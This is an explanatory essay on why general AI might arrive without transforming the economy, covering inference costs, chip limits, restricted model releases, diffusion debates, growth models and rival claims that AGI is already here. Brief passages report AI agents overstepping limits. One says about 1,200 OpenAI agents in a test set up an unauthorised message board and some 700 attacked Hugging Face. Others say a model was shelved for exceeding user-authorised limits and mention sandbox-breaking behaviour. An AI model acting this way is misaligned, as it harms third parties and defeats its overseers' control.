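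Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This happened because new records came from models that did far more computing per question, even as older levels of performance kept getting cheaper. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of reasoning puzzles. The first general AI could easily be this expensive.

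To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues examined models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this is close to the rate at which the initial training of models has become more efficient.

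Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI have since estimated a faster fall in price, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one of their examples. In early 2025, o3 reached a certain score on science questions at 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for such tests, and that real customers don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

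Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly. He measured list prices per token, a small piece of text, and adjusted them for the capability of the models on sale. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best value. That difference can't fully explain the gap between their results, because even the prices of the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by only about 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data. Prices per token also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses to finish a job.

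For employers, the price of a finished task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu published a result on the price of finished tasks in August 2026 but withdrew it in November because the data couldn't show whether that price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. There is still no good index of the price of finished AI tasks.

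The newest models seem to be getting cheaper to use. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Those figures are OpenAI's own, and the two releases were only eleven weeks apart. But agents make many requests to finish one task, and Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028.

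### How long would a hundredfold gap last?

If an AI is too expensive by some factor and its price falls at a steady rate, the wait is:

years = log(cost gap) / log(yearly fall in price)

The table applies this to an AI that costs a hundred times the break-even price.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman | 1.8 |
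| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms only | 4.2 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's price per token | About 9 |

If the price of reaching a fixed score keeps falling at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the gap closes in two to three years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a similar example, in which a job that at first costs $50,000 to do with AI costs $500 two years later if the fastest price declines continue.

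This extrapolation works only for jobs an AI can already do at some price, since otherwise there is no price to fall. It also covers only the cost of computing, not the cost of checking the results. In the earlier example, an attempt that starts at $2,000 reaches $20 on schedule only because checking is quick. If checking took half an hour, the gap would never close at that success rate.

The fall in cost may also slow. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance drops by about 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Over a year, the first rate cuts the cost 75-fold, while the second cuts it less than fivefold. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level may charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking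 profit margin, which can't shrink indefinitely.

The evidence on computing prices mostly supports Karnofsky's view that cost is a fairly minor obstacle between AGI and transformative AI. It has little bearing on the cost of checking the AI's work, which could matter more for a general AI that is capable but unreliable.

### How many copies could run at once?

Even if an AI were cheap enough for one employer to use, there might be too few copies to transform an economy, because each running copy needs chips and electricity. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second would draw 18 to 360 watts. At 360 watts each, 100 million copies would need 36 gigawatts, less than a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. But if general AI needed a hundred times as much energy per token, they would need 3,600 gigawatts,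 about as much electricity as the world generates.

The speed at which chips can read memory is another limit. To write a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, although one reading can serve many users at once. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI chips could together read 70 million terabytes a second by March 2026. If a general AI had to read one terabyte per token and each reading served 100 users, those chips could run about 140 million copies at 50 tokens a second, provided they did nothing else. At 100 terabytes per token, they could run only 1.4 million.

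Epoch AI found that this capacity had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in a little over three years, about as long as the cost gap might take to close. But chip factories and power stations would have to keep up, and a power station can take longer than that to build.

These figures are rough, partly because agents that read long documents use more energy and memory. But they show that an AI that is expensive because it needs a lot of computing will also be scarce. Its owner would probably sell it to whoever would pay most, so it might be used to design drugs and computer chips for years before it was used for routine office work such as answering email.

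### What did companies hold back in 2026?

Anthropic, which develops Claude, limited access to its most capable models for much of 2026. From April, it offered a preview of Claude Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access because the model could find security flaws in software. In June, Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for approved users.

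By November, the same arrangement applied to their successors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. At the end of the month, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

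These limits would hardly affect an architect or an accountant. The block on biology could matter more, because new medicines are one way AI might transform the world. But laboratories can apply for access to Mythos, so the block mainly affects those that don't apply or don't qualify.

OpenAI also withheld particular functions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use its full cyber abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release of everything else to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The company released the model even though it said the model came meaningfully close to AGI, as *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported.

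In late September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

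Competition probably helps explain why these delays were short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* gives the same prices for Fable 5.2. A company that held back its best model for years would lose customers to its rivals. A government that wanted a general AI for military use might accept a much longer delay.

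### Laws and proposed bans

Governments can also restrict models that companies want to sell. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control order. That restriction didn't last either, since Fable 5.2 was available to the public by November.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from August 2026. The powers apply to the EU market, so a company could keep selling the model elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A laboratory could therefore build a general AI and study it without selling it.

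In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement concerns AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, so an AI that matched an ordinary skilled worker might still be legal.

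Restrictions could produce a world with AGI but no transformation only if a rule, or a decision by the owners, let people build a general AI and then kept it from wide use. A ban on building AGI wouldn't have this result, because if it worked, there would be no AGI.

### How long could a restriction last?

A company that restricts access to its own model can't stop others from building a similar one. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these trailed the best closed models by about four months. If that gap held for general AI, one company's decision to restrict access to its system would delay public access by only months.

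The real delay could be longer, because these comparisons can only include closed models that outsiders can test. If a laboratory kept a general AI secret for six months before anyone outside could test it, and open-weight models took another four months to match it, the total delay would be ten months.

Rivals can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to prevent others from doing this without permission. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so a system with restricted access might be harder to copy than one on public sale. Test scores can also make rivals look closer to the leader than they are, since developers can train for well-known tests.

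Publishing the parameters of a general AI that is expensive to run wouldn't put it within everyone's reach, because people would still need the chips to run it. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models had most of the top scores.

A restriction lasting decades would have to cover every developer who could build a similar system, including those who publish their models. Most of the countries with enough chips would have to agree to it, and they would need some way to catch those that cheated. Once somebody published a general model, governments would have to restrict the computers that could run it, because they could hardly recall every copy.

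### Could general AI transform the world from inside a laboratory?

A general AI could transform the world without leaving its laboratory if the results of its work were released. The laboratory could sell a new battery, publish a treatment for cancer or release a cheaper AI, all developed by the restricted one. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI allows for this. But if the laboratory used its AI only to build better AI and kept every new version inside, life outside would stay much the same.

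High cost is less of an obstacle in a laboratory. Suppose an hour of a leading AI researcher's time is worth $500 to the company, and the AI again succeeds half the time and needs ten minutes of checking. The break-even price is about $167 an attempt, compared with $20 for the office task. At $150 an attempt, an AI would be much too expensive for the office task but still worth using for research, including research on making AI cheaper.

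AI companies already use their models this way to some extent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and notes that the company had been using the model internally. At Anthropic, according to TechRadar, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and more than 1,000 agents produced a working prototype in eight days. Both examples come from the companies themselves, and neither shows how much the models speed up AI research. The operating system is also a kind of software that people have built many times before.

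Chips would limit the research too, because the laboratory would need them for experiments as well as for running its AI researchers. If experiments took half of a project's time and AI made everything else instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

Even a doubling of research speed could make a restriction last longer, though. Suppose a laboratory starts four months ahead of the open-weight developers and then works twice as fast as they do. After a year, it has made two years' progress at their pace, so its lead has grown from four months to sixteen. Fast research inside one laboratory could therefore give it a lasting lead, which the restrictions of 2026 lacked, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how large that lead was.

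## How fast would general AI change the economy once people could use it?

Once general AI was cheap and available to everyone, it could probably take over much computer-based work within a few years. The rest of the economy might take several years or several decades, depending mainly on how much of the deployment work the AI could do itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers and economists on his podcast, thinks that real AGI would spread very quickly, and that slow uptake is a sign that AI still lacks something important.

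### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will have its effects as those did, through four processes:

- Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
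- Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
- Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: use spreads through society, often along with changes to firms, habits and laws.

Invention can move quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, because the benefits and risks come mostly from people using AI.

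Products take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate the work. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving, but the process took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Workers also know a great deal about their jobs that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

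Safety slows adoption too. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

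Even a free product takes time to change how people work. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The largest gains may require firms to reorganise, as they did when they adopted electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect no sudden shock when a company announces AGI. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks it can't yet do. They will also spend more time telling AI what they want and supervising it, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

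*AI as Normal Technology* has strong evidence for work in which mistakes can kill, but hospitals and self-driving cars are a poor guide to bookkeeping or advertising. It also relies on past technologies that people had to install. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### The case for a few years

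The main reason to expect general AI to spread faster than electric motors did is that it could perhaps redesign factories around itself, which motors couldn't do.

Patel argued in December 2025 that a real AGI would be easier to take on than a human employee, because it could read all of a company's files and messages within minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. It would also be less risky than hiring a person, because a firm that has tested one copy knows what it will get from the next. Employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year for office work, so Patel would expect them to buy far more AI if it could do the same work. He concludes that AI companies earn much less than this because their AI still lacks the necessary abilities, not because customers are slow to adopt it.

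Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research. If so, the speed of economic change depends heavily on how long it takes to put AI into ordinary workplaces.

Suppose a million firms each need 2,000 hours of expert help to reorganise around AI, and there are 100,000 experts who each work 2,000 hours a year. The experts need ten years to finish. If AI can do 90% of their work, they need only one. But if they spend 90% of their time winning over staff and waiting for approvals, and AI can do only the other 10%, they still need nine years.

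General AI might also make it unnecessary to reorganise old firms, because people could use it to start new ones. An insurance company that consisted mostly of AI agents would have no old departments, and it could take customers from rivals that were slow to reorganise. It would still need a licence, money to pay claims and some reason for customers to trust it. A new electricity grid or hospital would be much harder to set up this way.

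Checking the AI's work could also slow economic change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Agents can then do more work than people can afford to check, so verification limits growth even if intelligence is plentiful. AI could check other AI's work, but somebody would first have to establish that the checker was reliable.

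Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any information online and run any code it needs, but can't learn new skills from experience unless its developer retrains it. They think this would arguably be AGI. Patel regards learning on the job as one of the main abilities that today's models lack, so the machine he expects to spread quickly is more capable than theirs. Both views could be right about the machines they describe.

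### What the growth models assume

Economists have also modelled how fast an economy could grow once AI can do every kind of work. A single task that only people can do may limit growth, as with Jones and Tonetti's weak links.

If AI can't do some kinds of work, the effect on growth depends on which kinds. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its value. Possible examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, and Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples. The economy could still grow if customers always insisted on human waiters, but if power lines always needed human electricians, growth would eventually depend on the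 electricians.

Restrepo assumes that AI will become able to do all work at some finite cost in computing, including physical work done through machines, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. AI then takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it as well. Leaving aside any supplementary work that only people do, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace the workforce, and A is output per unit of computing. Because Q and H are added, more computing can increase output indefinitely, even if the number of workers stays the same.

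In an invented example, computing starts at 100 units and doubles every year, while human work stays at 300. Their total rises from 400 to 500, 700, 1,100 and 1,900. Annual growth is 25%, then 40%, 57% and 73%, and it approaches 100%, the growth rate of computing. Wages stay the same, but workers' share of income falls from 75% to 16% in four years. Growth that starts slowly can therefore become very fast, as the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor suggests.

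In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, although wages are on average higher than before AGI. A discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast gives one reason why people's share might shrink. People would still buy services from one another, but they would also buy goods from automated firms, while machines would not buy human services such as coffee made by a barista. Money would therefore flow from the human economy to the machine economy, with less coming back.

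A shortage of chips could limit the number of AI copies even more than the earlier estimates suggest. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If AI needed as many operations as a brain, all the world's computers could do the work of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The capacity figure relies on an estimate from 2023, and AI may need far fewer operations than a brain. Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up in the long run, so they don't show whether getting there would take ten years or a hundred.

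Restrepo treats the growth of computing as given. In other models, the economy spends part of its output on more AI and machines, which raise output again. In an ordinary economy, extra machines add less and less because there are only so many people to use them. If machines do all the work, this limit disappears, and without further technical progress the growth rate is:

growth = share of output invested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

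Suppose AI, robots and other capital are worth three times yearly output, roughly the ratio in many rich countries today. If the economy invests 30% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, it grows by 0.30 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or 5% a year. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to invest 105% of its output, which is impossible. But if capital produced goods equal to its own value every year, investing 40% of output would give growth of 35%. Full automation therefore leads to extremely fast growth only if capital quickly produces goods equal to its own value or technology keeps improving fast.

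*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive" growth in world output at 30% a year. Davidson thought such growth was plausible this century because AI could also do research. More output would pay for more AIs to do research, and their ideas would raise output further. Restrepo also considers AI that does research, but he finds steady exponential growth instead of a "singularity", in which growth becomes infinite. In his model, a richer economy can't speed up the growth of computing.

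In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it wasn't justified. GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, links investment in computing to automation and growth, and includes adjustment costs that make very rapid investment expensive.

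These models are useful for working out what full automation would do, but they can't settle the argument about diffusion, because they mostly assume that firms use AI wherever it is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that firms could do so quickly.

### Competence and coordination

AI could also be very capable on its own and still change the economy little because it works badly in groups. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue this in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. They think most tests of AI measure the wrong thing, because the tests compare one AI with one person, while the economy consists of competing organisations. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the theoretical paper behind the essay, distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

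The paper's main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence depends on its average score in each:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill, so their joint competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". An AI that scored 3 in both skills would be more competent than either person alone, but less so than the pair.

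Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. As a small firm grows, its workers can specialise, so each produces more. Beyond a certain size, they lose more from meetings and misunderstandings than they gain from specialising. In the example, the size at which output per worker is highest is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Average coordination score | Best size of firm |
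|---|---|
| 0.75 (the coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Higher competence raises output at every firm size but doesn't change which size is best. Once coordination exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so one giant firm of AI agents could take over a large market even if each agent had modest skills.

Imas and colleagues define "minimal AGI" as AI that at least matches the average person's competence and coordination but doesn't beat the best person at every task or pass the coordination threshold. When it arrives in their example, all fourteen people keep their jobs. But firms can rent as many copies of the AI as they like, which increases supply and lowers the price of what everyone produces. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, in units where one copy of the AI costs 1.

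If the AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination, its firms still have only about seven copies each. Specialists' wages fall to 0.39, less than a tenth of what they were before AI. Coordinators earn slightly more, at 0.48, because they make the AI copies more productive. If AI instead passes the coordination threshold while its task skills stay modest, some coordinators lose their jobs, and the specialists keep working in a smaller market.

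Imas therefore expects AI's impact to "show up in wages before market structure or employment". According to Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), the essay warns that steady employment doesn't prove AI is having no effect.

Wages may not fall much before people lose their jobs, though. In the main example, people will work for as little as 0.25. Imas and colleagues also try a version in which nobody will work for less than 1. As the AI's task skills improve, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces all its specialists, while their pay stays at 1. In a second case, the AI's coordination improves instead. When it reaches about 0.85, well below the threshold of 1, firms made up only of AI become cheaper, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. Job losses might therefore come before any drop in wages in a country where minimum wages or union agreements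 keep pay from falling.

Minimal AGI is also a low standard in the main example. Every specialist scores 9 in their own field, but the average person working alone has a competence of only 1.69, because almost everybody is bad at something. The finding that minimal AGI leaves employment unchanged therefore doesn't apply to AI that can match experts in every field. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. Their model compares economies that have already adjusted, so it doesn't show how long adjustment would take.

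There is some evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. In research that Imas and colleagues cite, groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an unsolved math problem, according to Infobae, but OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of the result to the number of agents.

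In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of control, because the agents weren't following their instructions. Infobae's columnist thinks it shows that agents can already coordinate when they quickly find out whether each step has worked. Employers need agents that can coordinate on assigned tasks, so the attack is only weak evidence that such agents could run a firm.

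If poor coordination is holding AI back, Patel is right that an ability is missing. Progress could then look slow for years and suddenly speed up once agents learned to work together, even if firms had become no better at adopting new technology.

### How could anyone tell which view is right?

The two sides make different assumptions about what general AI could do besides the job itself and how much people would let it do.

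| Question | Assumption behind decades | Assumption behind a few years |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn the unwritten parts of a job? | Developers and employers work them out in each industry | The AI learns them at work and shares them with its copies |
| Who reorganises the work? | People, at the speed that organisations can change | AI, or new firms built around it |
| Who checks the results? | People check much of the work | AI checks most of it reliably |
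| Can AI do every bottleneck task? | Some still need people, or wait for trials and permission | Yes, including physical work |

Estimates that general AI would change the economy within a few years rest on assumptions that are most plausible for work people already do entirely on computers. Where somebody has to build something, test it on patients or change the law, the assumptions behind estimates of decades are more plausible.

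Narayanan and Kapoor would see slow uptake as ordinary diffusion, while Patel would see it as evidence that the AI wasn't good enough. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would first have to test the AI's ability in the same kind of randomized workplace trial that could help to identify AGI. They would need to choose a job that the law allows AI to do and confirm that the AI did all of it as well as the staff, at a lower total cost, including the cost of checking its work. If most other firms still took ten years to use the AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case. Patel would have one if those firms switched within two or three years, or lost their customers to new firms that used AI.

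Researchers could get an earlier answer by recording how many hours of human work installing the same AI takes in one workplace after another. If the hundredth accountancy firm needs nearly as much help as the tenth, the number of people who can provide that help will limit how fast AI spreads. If the hours fall almost to zero because the AI installs itself, accountancy could change within a few years. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement in other workplaces, such as hospitals and building firms, before applying the result to the whole economy.

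## Has general AI already arrived without transforming the world?

General AI has arrived under some loose definitions, but probably not under stricter ones. AI has not yet transformed the world, so anyone who accepts a loose definition can say that AGI has arrived without transformation. But the best-known claims that AGI is here date back only to April 2025, which is too recent to show that this could last.

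### Who says AGI is here?

The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI on the day of its release. His post, Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), doesn't define AGI. He told readers to ask o3 a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He also predicted that AGI would be "not much of a social event", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. In a second post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he didn't mind if others refused to call o3 AGI, so long as they admitted that it beat people on a vast range of topics.

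Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, said he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but that they could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work and live, but so unreliable at others that it often took an expert to tell where they could be trusted.

Sam Altman has said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, although he added that it would in the long term. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he conceded that nobody had properly defined the term. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he would define as a system that could run a country, a major company or a large laboratory better than any person, even one using AI. In 2024, he predicted that AGI would arrive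 within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more systematic case in *Nature* in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent AI already exists. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and they didn't insist on the third, which few people could reach.

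The loudest claims that AGI had arrived came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne noted that OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI.

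Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, without defining it. He had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but Fortune (2026) reported him noting that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria calls such a company hypothetical until somebody produces one.

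### What do the doubters say?

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal as they go. The games require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra: 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In the second setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

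ARC Prize nevertheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games test only part of that ability because they have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real jobs lack. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the first setup, where Astra fell well short. The first score is better for comparing models because every company's model gets the same conditions, though the second may be more relevant to employers, who will use whatever memory features OpenAI provides. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that OpenAI revised five of its published results after the launch.

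Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepts that Astra is good. In the physics forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his first reaction that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". But Marcus rejected Huang's announcement, saying Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

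Marcus's fuller argument predates Astra. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high scores on known tests don't show general intelligence, partly because developers train models for those tests, and that two minds can give the same answer for different reasons. In one study they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

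This is a good reason to distrust a model outside test conditions. It is a weaker objection to calling the model AGI, since most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, without specifying how. Astra's success at unfamiliar games also partly rebuts the complaint about training for known tests.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied on people to set tasks, check results and correct mistakes. There is less public evidence about whether Astra has overcome these problems. Forrester points out that what Astra learned during a game was lost when the run ended, and that current models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but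 he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one person's experience with an older model, but it shows how a system can do a job and still save little time.

Some critics set the bar too high. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things that AI would have to do. Roytburg presents the list as a test of whether a system matches a well-educated adult, but one item is writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which almost no well-educated adult could do. Forrester's objection that several items are closer to superintelligence is fair.

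### Do today's systems meet the three main definitions?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work with little human direction. Astra doesn't meet that standard if physical work counts. If only computer work counts, it is less clear whether Astra qualifies, because nobody has compared it with people across most of the jobs in the economy. Brockman's evidence was mainly that Astra could fill in forms, use spreadsheets and browse the web very quickly. Many jobs include those tasks, but doing them quickly doesn't show that Astra can do the jobs themselves better than people, with little direction.

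On the grid by Morris and colleagues, today's systems easily count as "Emerging AGI". Astra may also have reached "Competent AGI", the level of the median skilled adult, and the games are evidence that it can learn new skills. But without a list of tasks and a pass mark, nobody can settle whether it has reached that level, because two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same failures are too many.

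Astra probably doesn't meet the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. Forrester observed that its learning ended with each run, which suggests that it still lacks long-term memory, as GPT-5 did. Saving notes outside the model helps, but Hendrycks and colleagues might treat that as a way of hiding the weakness.

These verdicts probably also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which did only slightly better on OpenAI's test of professional tasks. A system that could remember what it learned at work would be a much stronger reason to revise them than another few points on such a test.

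### Who gains from the answer?

Nearly everyone in this argument has an interest in its outcome. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra. Forrester, which also says AGI is here, sells companies advice on preparing for it.

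AI companies also have reasons to play AGI down. Shortly before the Astra launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said declaring it would have no significance. If the public believes AGI arrived and little happened, governments may feel less need to regulate the next model. Moving the goal to superintelligence also gives investors something larger to look forward to. One old reason for caution about declaring AGI is gone, since Brockman says it is no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contracts.

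Critics have interests too. Marcus has made a bet that depends on what AI can do, and ARC Prize is already planning its next test, which would have less purpose if AGI had arrived. These interests make a bare announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived much weaker evidence than a result outsiders can check, though they don't make anyone wrong.

### What has happened to the economy?

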